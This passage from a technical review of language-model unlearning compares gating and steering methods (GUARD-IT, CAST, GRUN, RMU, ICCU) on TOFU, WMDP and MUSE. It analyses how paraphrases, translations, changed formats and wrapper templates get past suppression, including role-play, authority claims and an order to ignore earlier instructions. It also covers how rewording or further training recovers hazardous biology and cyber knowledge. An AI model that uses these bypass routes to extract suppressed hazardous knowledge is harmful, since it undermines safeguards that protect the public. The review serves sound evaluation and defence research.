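| CEU | 0.57 (0.84) | 0.62 (0.84) | 0.62 (0.70) | 0.00 (0.37) | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.24) |
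| GUARD-IT | 0.64 (0.80) | 0.66 (0.84) | 0.58 (0.82) | 0.62 (0.81) | 0.61 (0.83) | 0.58 (0.83) |

GUARD-IT's main strength is consistency. Its utility stayed within 0.01 of the original model's in every setting, whereas CEU did well on the 1% set but made all three models collapse on the 5% set. However, UNDIAL beat GUARD-IT on the 5% set with the 3B and 8B models, at similar fluency. CEU beat it on the 1% set with the 8B model, though with less fluent text. SimNPO also scored higher on the 5% set with the 8B model (0.65), but its fluency was only 0.58.

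Steering worked least well on the 8B model. When asked how one invented author's parents' jobs had influenced him, the steered 3B model made up a father who was a chef, while the 8B model still correctly answered that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The default steering strength, α, may have been too low. On the 1% set, a joint search over the settings raised α from 0.3 to 0.8 and the 8B average from 0.58 to 0.64, but on the 5% set the average rose by only 0.01.

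GUARD-IT also passed the forget-quality test on the 1% set at all three sizes (p-values of 0.77, 0.92 and 0.63) but failed it on the 5% set at all three (p-values below 0.01). On other model families, it had the best average on both Gemma 4 models and the smaller Qwen 3.5 model, but UNDIAL beat it on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 0.48 to 0.41 on the 1% set.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU's published figures are slightly worse on both, at 28.2% and 57.5%. Zephyr-7B's accuracy should still be about 43% on any cybersecurity questions the gate misses. If its accuracy on the steered questions was 25%, the gate can have missed at most about 8% of them.

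On MUSE's news articles, GUARD-IT came very close to the reference model on word-for-word recall (19.9, against 20.8), utility (55.3, against 55.0) and membership inference (−1.0, against 0). But it scored far too low on questions about the articles (0.7, against 33.1). Two training methods came much closer on these questions, at 31.3 and 29.0, but had lower utility.

GUARD-IT overshot again on the Harry Potter books, scoring 0.5 against the reference's 28.9. Turani and colleagues treat scores of zero on this measure as a sign of collapse in other methods. GUARD-IT's low score is weaker evidence of collapse because its utility was 69.6, close to the reference's 74.5, while no training method got above 52.7. Its membership inference score of −25.5 was still slightly worse than four of the five training methods' scores.

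Steering also overshot in membership inference attacks on TOFU. The attacks score 1 when they perfectly separate forget-set examples from unseen ones and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. Scores for four of the five attacks dropped from about 1 to about 0.25, because steering made the forgotten answers less likely than answers the model had never seen. An attacker who knew this could reverse the attack's guesses and score about 0.75.

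New deletion requests only need another preparation phase. After ten requests in a row, the average was still 0.62 on the 1B model and 0.61 on the 3B model, while half of the training runs in the same test ended at 0.00. However, unlike ICCU, which discards its examples, GUARD-IT clusters all the accumulated forget documents again each time. An operator who follows this procedure has to keep the data that people asked to have deleted, or at least vectors made from it.

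### Choosing the threshold

Suppose one user asks "Where was Tomas Rehak born?" and the query's highest similarity to any centroid is 0.71. That is above the threshold of 0.55, so the software steers the model away from the answer. Another user asks "Where was T. R. Almond born?", using Rehak's pen name, and the highest similarity is 0.48. The software doesn't intervene, and the model answers "Trieste". A higher steering strength wouldn't help, because steering is never applied to the second query.

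A threshold of 0.45 would catch both. But a question about another invented author's birthplace might score 0.47, and the software would now steer the model away from that answer too.

TOFU has many such questions. The distribution of similarities for its retain set peaks near 0.42, so a threshold there would probably catch about half of the set. Even a threshold of 0.55 catches the retain set's highest-scoring questions. Turani and colleagues chose the threshold to separate the forget set from 5,000 samples of ordinary web text, nearly all of which scored well below 0.55. They didn't tune it on the retain set.

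They also tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 on the 1B model. At 0.3 and below, the gate acted on a large share of harmless queries, and both utility and fluency fell as the steering got stronger. At 0.5 and 0.6, utility and fluency stayed stable at every steering strength, but suppression was slightly weaker for queries near the boundary.

ICCU shows the same trade-off. When Pan and Wang loosened its threshold from a distance of 0.20 to 0.45, refusals on MMLU rose sharply if the gate worked alone. With the rule check behind it, the rise was much smaller. (A distance of 0.45 is a similarity of 0.55, but the two methods use different encoders, so the numbers don't mean the same thing.)

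### How often the gate is wrong

At a threshold of 0.55, GUARD-IT's gate fired on 86% of the originally worded questions in TOFU's 5% forget set and on 1% of unrelated questions. About 28 of the 200 forget-set questions therefore went to the unmodified model. Turani and colleagues elsewhere describe the forget set as lying above the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a 14% miss rate. One possible explanation is that the stored examples include answers, which incoming questions lack.

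The 1% figure comes from held-out TOFU questions. These are a harder test than web text, but we can't infer from them how the gate would handle the questions people send to a chatbot. The evidence from MUSE's books is even weaker, because the retain set in that comparison has only 12 texts.

A small error rate can still matter when forbidden queries are rare. If a service receives a million queries a day and 1,000 of them concern the forget set, a gate with these two rates would flag 860 of those and about 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the steered queries would then be harmless. The real false-positive rate on everyday questions may well be far below 1%, but nobody has measured it.

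### Why word matching did just as well

Turani and colleagues also replaced the encoder with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not represent meaning, yet on the 1B model and the 1% forget set it matched the encoder's trade-off between suppression and utility across the whole range of thresholds and strengths. They conclude that the gate only has to detect a topic, and that fine differences in meaning matter little.

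That may be true of TOFU, but a simpler reason is that nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, as Thaker and colleagues point out. Invented names are very rare words, so a gate can decide mostly by spotting a name like "Rehak". When they searched the model's answers for the names of forgotten authors, they blocked 100% of forget-set answers on the 1% set, 94% on the 5% set and 92% on the 10% set, with no mistakes on the retain set.

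The tie between BM25 and the encoder is weak evidence about gates in general, because TOFU contains almost no questions that need an understanding of meaning. A good encoder therefore has little chance to show an advantage. Biosecurity questions, by contrast, have no single name to look for. Turani and colleagues accept that a stronger encoder might help where the forget and retain sets overlap more. Thaker and colleagues advise benchmark builders to include enough connections between examples that sorting them isn't trivial.

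### A classifier, or a model asked to judge

A developer with labelled examples can train a gate instead of setting a similarity threshold. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, which computes

g(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

from a hidden state h and flags the query when g is above 0.5. Training adjusts only w and b. Thaker and colleagues put such a classifier on top of Llama-2-7B to check answers on TOFU. It blocked between 97% and 99% of forget-set answers, and the system still answered between 93% and 99% of retain-set questions correctly.

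Pan and Wang applied a similar classifier to questions and scored 100% on all three forget sets. It flagged none of the retain set for the 10% split but 9.7% for the 1% split, mostly because of the same overlap between splits that affected ICCU's figures. These scores overstate the classifier's accuracy because Pan and Wang tested it on its training questions, and they say that it benefits from overfitting. They couldn't run it on WMDP because WMDP has no labelled retain set.

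Asking a language model to judge the queries avoids the training but seems much less reliable. Pan and Wang gave the model a list of forgotten authors and asked whether each question was about any of them. Llama-3-8B flagged 67.5% of the 1% forget set and about half of the two larger ones, but it also wrongly flagged roughly 15% to 18% of the retain sets. Llama-2-7B caught no more than 22.5% of any forget set. When Thaker and colleagues used the same model to check answers instead of questions, it blocked far too much. Their prompt was also worded differently, so small changes in the setup apparently make a large difference.

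A gate on the output also can't work on WMDP, where the answers are single letters that don't show whether the question was dangerous. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions, using Llama-2-7B and the college-exam prompt that Pan and Wang later reused. When the filter rejected a question, they told the answering model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 47.5% on biology and from 44.0% to 37.4% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy much further, to 31.2% and 28.2%. The filter also relies on a shortcut. It separates expert questions from student ones, which happens to be how WMDP differs from MMLU, so it would be just as likely to flag a hard but harmless question.

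### Gates inside the model: CAST and GRUN

Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses the model's own hidden states to decide when to steer, so it needs no separate encoder. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced it for refusing harmful requests. CAST uses a behaviour vector to steer the model toward refusal and a condition vector to detect when to do so. Developers find the condition vector by comparing the model's hidden states on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, as *PatchBench* (2026) describes. For each query, the software computes the cosine between the query's hidden state and the condition vector, and steers if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

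*C-ΔΘ* (2026) gives the usual procedure for choosing the layer, the threshold and the side, which is to search all combinations for the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that get flagged. The check happens once, while the model processes the prompt. If it flags the prompt, the steering applies to every token the model then writes.

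A gate chosen this way can fail badly on prompts unlike those in the search. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST reduced accuracy to 0% on two maths tests, MATH and GSM8K, for every model tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. A stricter gate can miss text that needs steering. In tests on toxic text, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that a strict gate often didn't fire, and in those cases increasing the strength of the steering made no difference.

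GRUN, short for Gated Representation Unlearning, trains the gate and the intervention together. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, got the idea from studying models trained with gradient difference and NPO. Before training, forget-set questions had much the same hidden states as retain-set questions and questions the models had never seen. Afterwards they formed a group of their own. When the researchers combined an ordinary question with a forget-set question in one prompt, the models got worse at the ordinary one as well. The training had in effect built a gate into the weights, and GRUN makes that gate explicit:

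h′ = h + g(h) × Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here R picks out a few directions in the hidden state, Wh + b gives the values the state should have in those directions, and Rᵀ turns the difference into a change to the full hidden state. Like the classifier above, the gate g is a small regression whose output lies between 0 and 1. A raw score of 3 gives 0.95 and nearly the whole change, a score of 0 gives 0.5 and half the change, and a score of −3 gives 0.05 and almost no change. GUARD-IT's threshold doesn't allow a partial change. Training minimises an ordinary unlearning loss plus a penalty when g is far from 1 on the forget set or far from 0 on the retain set. The software applies the change at the prompt's last token, in three of the later layers.

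The software gives each new deletion request its own gate and its own change, then adds them all together. It multiplies the sum by a factor that shrinks as requests accumulate, so earlier suppression might weaken.

Turani and colleagues ran CAST and GRUN on TOFU. The table shows Mem, with fluency in brackets. GRUN appears twice because its training can use either gradient ascent or NPO.

| Method | 1B, 1% set | 3B, 1% set | 8B, 1% set | 1B, 5% set | 3B, 5% set | 8B, 5% set |
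|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.58 (0.72) | 0.24 (0.82) | 0.08 (0.81) | 0.56 (0.63) | 0.58 (0.64) | 0.49 (0.75) |
| GRUN, gradient ascent | 0.99 (0.24) | 0.99 (0.04) | 0.99 (0.06) | 0.99 (0.12) | 0.99 (0.27) | 0.99 (0.17) |
| GRUN, NPO | 0.61 (0.41) | 0.64 (0.07) | 0.07 (0.82) | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.83) |
| GUARD-IT | 0.68 (0.80) | 0.66 (0.84) | 0.54 (0.82) | 0.63 (0.81) | 0.57 (0.83) | 0.53 (0.83) |

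CAST suppressed knowledge of the authors in some cases and hardly at all in others. It lowered utility in every case, from 0.60 to 0.39 in the worst, evidently because its gate fired on questions it should have ignored. The comparison may be a little unfair, since Turani and colleagues describe a version that checks each token, whereas *C-ΔΘ* describes a single check on the prompt.

In tests by Turani and colleagues, GRUN either produced gibberish or, with NPO on the 8B model, stopped suppressing the unwanted knowledge. Ren, Dai and colleagues had reported near-perfect unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They scored forgetting by ROUGE-L, which counts gibberish as successful forgetting, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Turani and colleagues also did not test the version of GRUN that trains the model to say "I don't know", which might have stayed fluent.

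With NPO, GRUN's utility stayed within 0.03 of the original model's in all six cases, even when its forget-set answers were nonsense. This suggests that the gate left other questions alone and that the problem was the intervention it activated. Testing whether a trained gate beats a similarity threshold would require using each to control the same intervention, as Turani and colleagues did with BM25.

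## What happens when the query is reworded

A gate or a trained model learns from particular examples which questions to act on, but users ask in their own words, so suppression that works only on the developer's wording protects very little.

Published tests seem to disagree, with some reporting that reworded questions bring back a good deal of suppressed knowledge and others finding that paraphrasing changes almost nothing. But the tests cover different methods and kinds of rewording, and researchers put the reworded questions to the original model in only some of them. If a model fine-tuned on Tomas Rehak's biography fails to answer "In which city did Tomas Rehak come into the world?" before unlearning, its failure to say "Trieste" afterward isn't evidence of suppression.

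### Paraphrases of questions about invented people and companies

Most of the encouraging results come from paraphrased questions. Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR, which redirects a model's hidden states toward a refusal, on GPT-4 paraphrases of questions from PISTOL, a benchmark of synthetic contracts. They used a version of LUNAR that trains several layers instead of one (three in Llama-2-7B). ROUGE-1 on the forget set rose from 0.007 to 0.019 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.012 to 0.025 on Qwen2-7B, and fell from 0.060 to 0.036 on Gemma-7B.

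The first two scores more than doubled, but they are still close to zero. Many of PISTOL's answers are very short, such as a date, so a leaked answer would raise the score a lot. Skipping the layers that LUNAR had trained gave scores between 0.12 and 0.15, which Shen and colleagues attributed mostly to stray matching words and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Scores of 0.02 to 0.04 therefore look like noise.

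The test included neither the original models nor any competing method, so readers can see that LUNAR passed but can't tell how hard the test was.

GUARD-IT steers a model's hidden states when a similarity gate fires. Turani and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU's 1% forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. They varied the steering strength and plotted suppression, utility and fluency for the original questions and for paraphrases. The curves for the two sets were identical, though the paper doesn't give the numerical values. It also doesn't report how often the gate fired on the paraphrases, which would be the most direct check.

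Rewording a question could change whether the gate catches it. The gate is described as "paraphrase-invariant by construction" because its encoder learned to place paraphrases close together, but that description is too strong. The gate missed 14% of the originally worded questions in the 5% set, so some questions already sit near the threshold, and a small shift in the encoder's vector could move others across it.

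In a second experiment, Turani and colleagues paraphrased the stored examples instead of the user's questions. When they computed the steering vectors from this paraphrased forget set, steering still worked but was weaker, by the same amount for both sets of questions. This could matter in practice because a person who asks for deletion may describe the facts without supplying the exact training text.

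Pan and Wang measured only how often a filter detects a forget-set question. They compared ICCU, which matches queries to written rules, with the trained classifier described in the previous section. On TOFU's three forget sets, ICCU refused 95.0%, 94.0% and 94.0% of paraphrased questions, compared with 97.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of the original questions. On the largest set, it therefore refused slightly more paraphrases than originals.

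The classifier flagged 95.0%, 93.5% and 92.0% of the paraphrases, down from 100% on all three sets. Its perfect scores came from the questions it had trained on, so the paraphrases give a better estimate of its accuracy. On the largest set, it missed 32 of 400 questions, while ICCU missed 24.

Every question the filters miss reaches the answering model. Pan and Wang ran the filters on models that had never learned about the fictional authors in TOFU, so they measured how many questions would get through, but not how many of those a model with the knowledge would answer correctly.

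### Translated questions

The classifier caught far fewer translated questions than ICCU, which uses a multilingual encoder. On the 10% forget set, the classifier flagged 49% of questions in French, 12% in Portuguese and 11% in Russian, while ICCU refused 94%, 93% and 95%.

The classifier did somewhat better on the smallest set, flagging 80% of French questions and 20% of Russian ones. That set covers only two authors, so the difference may come from those two names rather than the set's size.

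ICCU's coverage in Russian came with more wrong refusals: it refused 4.9% of questions about the authors it was supposed to leave alone, compared with 0.6% in the original wording. The classifier wrongly refused only 0.2% in Russian, but only because it had almost stopped flagging questions.

Pan and Wang claim robustness only to "many" cross-lingual queries, and these three languages are all major European ones. They also don't show that a model fine-tuned on English biographies could answer the Russian questions. If it couldn't, less would leak when the classifier fails than the figures suggest.

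### Text added around the question

A user can also keep the question's wording and add text around it. Turani and colleagues put each question from the 5% set into seven templates, including role-play, a claim of authority and an order to ignore earlier instructions. The gate fired on 74% of these queries, down from 86% without a template, so about a quarter of the templated queries reached the unmodified model.

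The templates also seem to have made the model worse at answering. With the gate switched off, the model's ROUGE-L was 0.63 on the wrapped questions, lower than its 0.72 on plain questions even with the gated refusal instruction. With GUARD-IT's steering on, it scored 0.37 on wrapped questions and 0.56 on plain ones. If Turani and colleagues computed these scores in the same way, an attacker would have done better with the plain questions.

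Like the command to ignore instructions, a role-play template hardly changed ICCU's refusal rate, which was 95.0%, 95.5% and 94.0% on the three sets.

Neither pair of tests covers a plain instruction or examples in the prompt. Testing the examples on reworded questions would add little, because they suppressed almost nothing even on the original questions. A plain instruction applies to every query, however it is worded, but a model might obey it for some wordings and not others.

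### Hazardous topics after RMU

The best-known warning about rewording is *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), which tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, both now old models. It used three sets of multiple-choice questions: WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, and ten biology and medicine subjects from MMLU. For the MMLU subjects, Doshi and Stickland had trained the models to forget all of biology, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set.

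They then changed the questions in several ways. Some changes reworded the question, for example by translating it, using plainer vocabulary or changing its style. Another put five solved questions from an unrelated subject before the real one. This kept the wording the same but encouraged the model to answer. For each model, they reported whichever change gave the highest accuracy.

Doshi and Stickland counted unanswered questions as wrong and chose training settings that brought accuracy on the original questions below 20%. Guessing would score 25%. A model that scores 6% has mostly stopped answering, so a rise from 6% may mean only that it has started to guess.

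Their figures can be used to check this, because they also include each model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Dividing overall accuracy by that figure gives the share of questions the model answered. The table shows the six results for RMU, in percent.

| Model and questions | Most effective change | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU biology | Translation | 9.7 → 29.8 | 25 → 96 | 38.6 → 31.2 |
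| Llama-3-8B, MMLU biology | Solved examples | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 34.2 → 42.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Bio | Translation | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39.1 → 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP-Bio | Solved examples | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Cyber | Solved examples | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 39.8 → 37.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP-Cyber | Plainer vocabulary | 6.0 → 16.4 | 18 → 60 | 33.6 → 27.4 |

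Accuracy rose by 97% to 207% in relative terms, but mostly because the models answered more questions. In four of the six cases, they got a smaller share of the questions they answered right. On cybersecurity questions, for example, Llama-3-8B went from answering about one in six to three in five, and got 27% of those right, which is hardly better than guessing.

Some knowledge was still accessible. Llama-3-8B scored 37.6% on MMLU biology, well above chance but far below the original model's 69.6%. On WMDP-Cyber, Zephyr-7B was correct on 37% of the questions it answered, not much below the original model's 44%, though those may have been the easier questions.

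The figures probably overstate the leaks, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But Doshi and Stickland don't give the original models' scores on the changed questions. A translated biology question is probably harder for the original model too, so 29% could be a larger share of what the model would have known in that language.

These rewordings recovered only a small part of the knowledge, but RMU had not removed it. After 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary web text, accuracy on WMDP-Bio returned to 65.7% on Zephyr-7B and 72.0% on Llama-3-8B, about where it had been before unlearning. Anyone who could train the model could still easily recover the knowledge.

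### The 1,750% rise

Doshi and Stickland's abstract reports an "over ten-fold increase in accuracy", and their introduction gives a maximum of 1,750%. Both figures are for LLMU, not RMU. LLMU trains the model to make forget-set text less likely, with a second term that keeps its predictions on other text close to the original ones. Because LLMU doesn't target the hidden states, its results are weak evidence about representation engineering.

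The 1,750% comes from Llama-3-8B on WMDP-Cyber, which has 1,987 questions. After LLMU, the model scored 1.0%, or about 20 correct answers. Translation raised that to 17.8%, or about 354. The rounded scores give

(17.8 − 1.0) ÷ 1.0 = 16.8, or 1,680%,

and the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones. The new score is still lower than guessing would give (about 497 correct) and much lower than the original model's 46.6% (about 926).

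On WMDP-Bio, translation raised the same model's accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4%. The relative rise of 1,150% is smaller than in the famous result, but the leak is more serious because accuracy rose by 34 percentage points, compared with 17 for the famous result.

Models also gave better answers after LLMU than after RMU. After LLMU, Llama-3-8B answered only about 2% of the original cybersecurity questions and 38% of the translated ones, but about half of its answers were right in both cases, which is close to its accuracy before LLMU. LLMU seems to have left the knowledge intact where it failed to stop the model from answering. However, no change to the questions raised Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber after LLMU.

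### Changed question formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether suppression carries over from one type of question to another in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They used facts about 200 well-known people that Llama-3-8B had learned in its original training. They measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in three formats: an ordinary question, a sentence with a blank at the end, and multiple choice.

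Before unlearning, these probabilities were 46.1% on ordinary questions, 77.5% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 71.5% on multiple choice. Rejection tuning, which trains the model on question-answer pairs in which it declines to answer, lowered them to 19.3%, 51.1% and 67.4%, which are relative falls of 58%, 34% and only 6%. DPO, which also trained on question-answer pairs, showed the same pattern.

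Rejection tuning lowered the probability of the correct answer by nearly the same amount on ordinary questions (26.8 percentage points) and fill-in-the-blank questions (26.4 points). Ye and colleagues nevertheless present the fill-in-the-blank result as a failure to transfer. The relative fall was smaller on these questions because the model started out much surer of the answer when it only had to complete a sentence. After tuning, it still gave the correct answer a probability of over one half, which matters more than the size of the fall to a user trying to get at the fact.

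The multiple-choice failure is harder to dispute. Rejection tuning lowered the probability by only four points, which is less than a tenth of the possible drop even if 25% is the lowest score to expect with four options.

Gradient ascent and NPO, which trained on running text about each person, did better on formats other than ordinary questions. Gradient ascent cut the probability by 42% on ordinary questions, 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice, and NPO's figures were similar. The format of the training text evidently affects which questions a method suppresses. None of the four methods trained on multiple-choice questions, and none came close to suppressing the answers to them.

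Ye and colleagues use these results to argue for their own method, so they had a reason to look for failures. But they tested the original model in every format, which makes their comparison easier to interpret than most.

### Paraphrased TOFU questions

Choi and colleagues provide the most useful single test of paraphrasing, because they tested the original model and several competing methods on the same questions. They used Llama-3.2-1B and questions from TOFU's 1% forget set, paraphrased by a GPT model. They chose each method's settings using the original questions and kept them for the paraphrases.

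All the methods change the weights without targeting hidden states:

- BLUR treats forgetting as the first priority and then restores as much utility as it can.
- PDU forgets under a fixed limit on the loss of utility.
- Dual AdamW keeps separate running statistics for its forgetting and retaining updates.
- Sharp Min–Max also tries to make the result depend less on small changes to the weights when it retains, and more when it forgets.
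- SAUL, Choi and colleagues' own method, stops pushing once forgetting reaches a set target.

The table gives three measures: ROUGE-L on the forget set, the share of paraphrased forget-set questions whose answers a GPT model judged correct, and a combined score for paraphrased questions about everything else.

| Method | ROUGE-L, original wording | ROUGE-L, paraphrase | Judged correct, paraphrase | Other questions |
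|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| BLUR | 0.28 | 0.44 | 49.0% | 65.6% |
| PDU | 0.17 | 0.34 | 36.7% | 56.1% |
| Sharp Min–Max | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.5% | 48.7% |
| SAUL | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.5% | 62.9% |
| Dual AdamW | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5% | 55.9% |

The first row may be the most important, because it shows that paraphrasing alone halved the original model's ROUGE-L score and cut its accuracy on the authors it was supposed to remember from 90% to 57%. Fine-tuning had taught the model to answer particular questions at least as much as it had taught it facts about people. Any paraphrase test on TOFU therefore starts with a model that can no longer give many of the answers it gave to the original wording.

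BLUR's suppression disappeared when measured against that lower starting point. On the original questions, its ROUGE-L was about a third of the original model's. On the paraphrases, the two models had the same ROUGE-L and nearly the same share of correct answers. PDU kept only part of its effect. Its ROUGE-L of 0.34 was about three-quarters of the original model's, so its suppression was weaker than that fairly low score alone would suggest.

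The other methods in the table still worked on the reworded questions, with at most 1.5% of answers judged correct. They had suppressed the knowledge much more strongly on the original questions. This suggests that a method that leaves a moderate score on the original questions may have little effect on reworded ones, although a few methods tested on 40 questions are too small a sample to establish a rule.

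Choi and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.13 for SAUL, with a spread of ±0.22. Four runs at 0.03 and one at 0.53 would produce those figures, so suppression may have been erratic in a single run. However, the judge found almost no correct answers, so the high-scoring text may have repeated the form of the answers without the facts. Sharp Min–Max shows a similar spread.

### The results side by side

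The table below shows the main results, with arrows running from the original wording to the new one. All of these tests used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Type of method | Method and model | Rewording | Forget set | Measure | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | LUNAR, Llama-2-7B | Paraphrase | PISTOL | ROUGE-1 | 0.007 → 0.019 | Its designers |
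| Representation | LUNAR, Gemma-7B | Paraphrase | PISTOL | ROUGE-1 | 0.060 → 0.036 | Its designers |
| Representation | LUNAR, Qwen2-7B | Paraphrase | PISTOL | ROUGE-1 | 0.012 → 0.025 | Its designers |
| Representation | GUARD-IT, Llama-3.2-1B | Paraphrase | TOFU, 1% | Mem, utility, fluency | Matching curves | Its designers |
| Representation | GUARD-IT, Llama-3.2-1B | Added text | TOFU, 5% | Gate fires | 86% → 74% | Its designers |
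| Representation | RMU, Zephyr-7B | Translation | WMDP-Bio | Accuracy | 14.6% → 29.3% | Outside researchers |
| Representation | RMU, Llama-3-8B | Plainer vocabulary | WMDP-Cyber | Accuracy | 6.0% → 16.4% | Outside researchers |
| Prompt | ICCU, Llama filter | Paraphrase | TOFU, 10% | Refusals | 92.5% → 94.0% | Its designers |
| Prompt | ICCU, Llama filter | Russian | TOFU, 10% | Refusals | 92.5% → 94.5% | Its designers |
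| Filter | Classifier on Llama | Paraphrase | TOFU, 10% | Refusals | 100% → 92.0% | ICCU's designers |
| Filter | Classifier on Llama | Russian | TOFU, 10% | Refusals | 100% → 11.3% | ICCU's designers |
| Other weight edit | LLMU, Llama-3-8B | Translation | WMDP-Cyber | Accuracy | 1.0% → 17.8% | Outside researchers |
| Other weight edit | Rejection tuning, Llama-3-8B | Multiple choice | Famous people | Fall in answer's probability | 58% → 6% | Designers of a rival |
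| Other weight edit | Gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B | Multiple choice | Famous people | Fall in answer's probability | 42% → 20% | Designers of a rival |
| Other weight edit | BLUR, Llama-3.2-1B | Paraphrase | TOFU, 1% | ROUGE-L | 0.28 → 0.44 | SAUL's designers |
| Other weight edit | SAUL, Llama-3.2-1B | Paraphrase | TOFU, 1% | ROUGE-L | 0.02 → 0.13 | Its designers |

### Do the results conflict?

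The reports of robustness and leakage don't strictly contradict each other, because these studies don't include two tests of the same method on the same kind of rewording. Most of the reports of robustness are about LUNAR, GUARD-IT and ICCU, none of which appears in the reports of leakage.

The kind of rewording explains part of the difference. The clearest example is the classifier, which caught 92% of paraphrases but only 11% of Russian translations of the same 400 questions. If Pan and Wang had tested only paraphrases, both filters would have looked equally robust. LUNAR and GUARD-IT have passed only the paraphrase test, which is the easier of the two.

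It doesn't explain everything, because BLUR failed even when the questions were only paraphrased. Dual AdamW suppressed nearly every answer in the same test, with the same model and questions. Some methods are more sensitive than others to even small changes in wording.

Paraphrases also vary in strength. Choi and colleagues and Turani and colleagues both paraphrased TOFU questions for the same base model and the same 1% forget set. Choi and colleagues' paraphrases halved the original model's ROUGE-L, while Turani and colleagues' left every curve unchanged, so "robust to paraphrase" means quite different things in the two papers. Turani and colleagues' paraphrases may have been milder, or their Mem measure may depend less on the question, since parts of it give the model the opening of the true answer.

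Who writes the paraphrases probably matters too. Shen and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both used GPT models. A model rephrasing a question about an invented person has to keep the name, which is the most distinctive word in the query, or nobody could answer the question. People who want an answer are less predictable and may misspell the name, ask in fragments or refer to something earlier in the conversation.

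The size of the forget set seems to matter less, at least for paraphrases. ICCU's refusal rate was 95% on 40 questions and 94% on 400, and the classifier's was 95% and 92%. The subject may matter more, because TOFU and PISTOL questions are about named people and companies, whereas WMDP covers whole fields with no single name to recognise. Pan and Wang tested ICCU on WMDP only in the original wording, so how well it handles reworded WMDP questions is unknown.

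The LUNAR, GUARD-IT, ICCU and SAUL papers each test their own method and conclude that it is robust. Their figures may well be right, but researchers have little reason to keep searching for the rewording that most damages their own method. Doshi and Stickland, who had no method of their own to defend, did search for the most damaging rewordings. If they had tested LUNAR in the same way, its highest score might have come from a translation or a multiple-choice question rather than a paraphrase.

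The table has no results for aliases or linked facts, such as a question that uses Rehak's pen name or asks which sea borders his birthplace. These questions would be much harder for GUARD-IT and ICCU than paraphrases, because they might no longer resemble anything in the forget set. A fair test would include them, along with translations and changed formats, and run the same questions on LUNAR, GUARD-IT, ICCU and the original model.

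## Why rewording gets through, and what has been tried against it

A reworded question can reach suppressed knowledge in at least four ways. The method may push hidden states in a direction that works for only some wordings, or training may have tied the suppression to one type of question. A gate may fail to detect the topic. Since the knowledge usually stays in the weights, any input that avoids the suppression can still bring it out.

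Only some of the evidence comes from changing the question. Other experiments round a model's weights or train it further. These can show that the model still has the knowledge, but they don't test whether a new wording would bring it out, so that has to be inferred.

### Directions fitted to particular wordings

Nullify computes its correction with a matrix fitted to the forget-set questions. In the two-number example, the correction is proportional to the first coordinate of a query's hidden state. "Where was Tomas Rehak born?" has the state (5, 1) and gets the full correction of (−2.4, 0.8). If a reworded version has the state (2, 3), its first coordinate is 2/5 as large, so it gets 2/5 of the correction, (−0.96, 0.32), and ends at (1.04, 3.32).

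The example shows only how the correction shrinks. The state (2, 3) was already closer to the abstaining average than to the answering one, so the numbers don't predict what the model would say. A wording can also reverse the correction. A state of (−1, 3) would get a correction of (0.48, −0.16), which pushes it toward answering.

A fixed vector gives every query the same push, but the effect can differ between queries. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that vectors often carry over to new prompts, but that for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt stop them from working well. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a significant share of inputs in that study moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. This was partly because the models favoured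 certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data was balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat, so the problem seems to lie more in the data than in the model.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed attempts at steering into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's hidden state pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. The percentages are rough because the four types overlap a good deal, with silhouette scores between 0.32 and 0.59.

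These studies steered models toward behaviours and concepts rather than suppressing facts, so they offer only indirect evidence about reworded questions. GUARD-IT offers more direct evidence. Its steering was weaker with a paraphrased forget set, so Turani and colleagues concluded that the directions depend on the text used to extract them.

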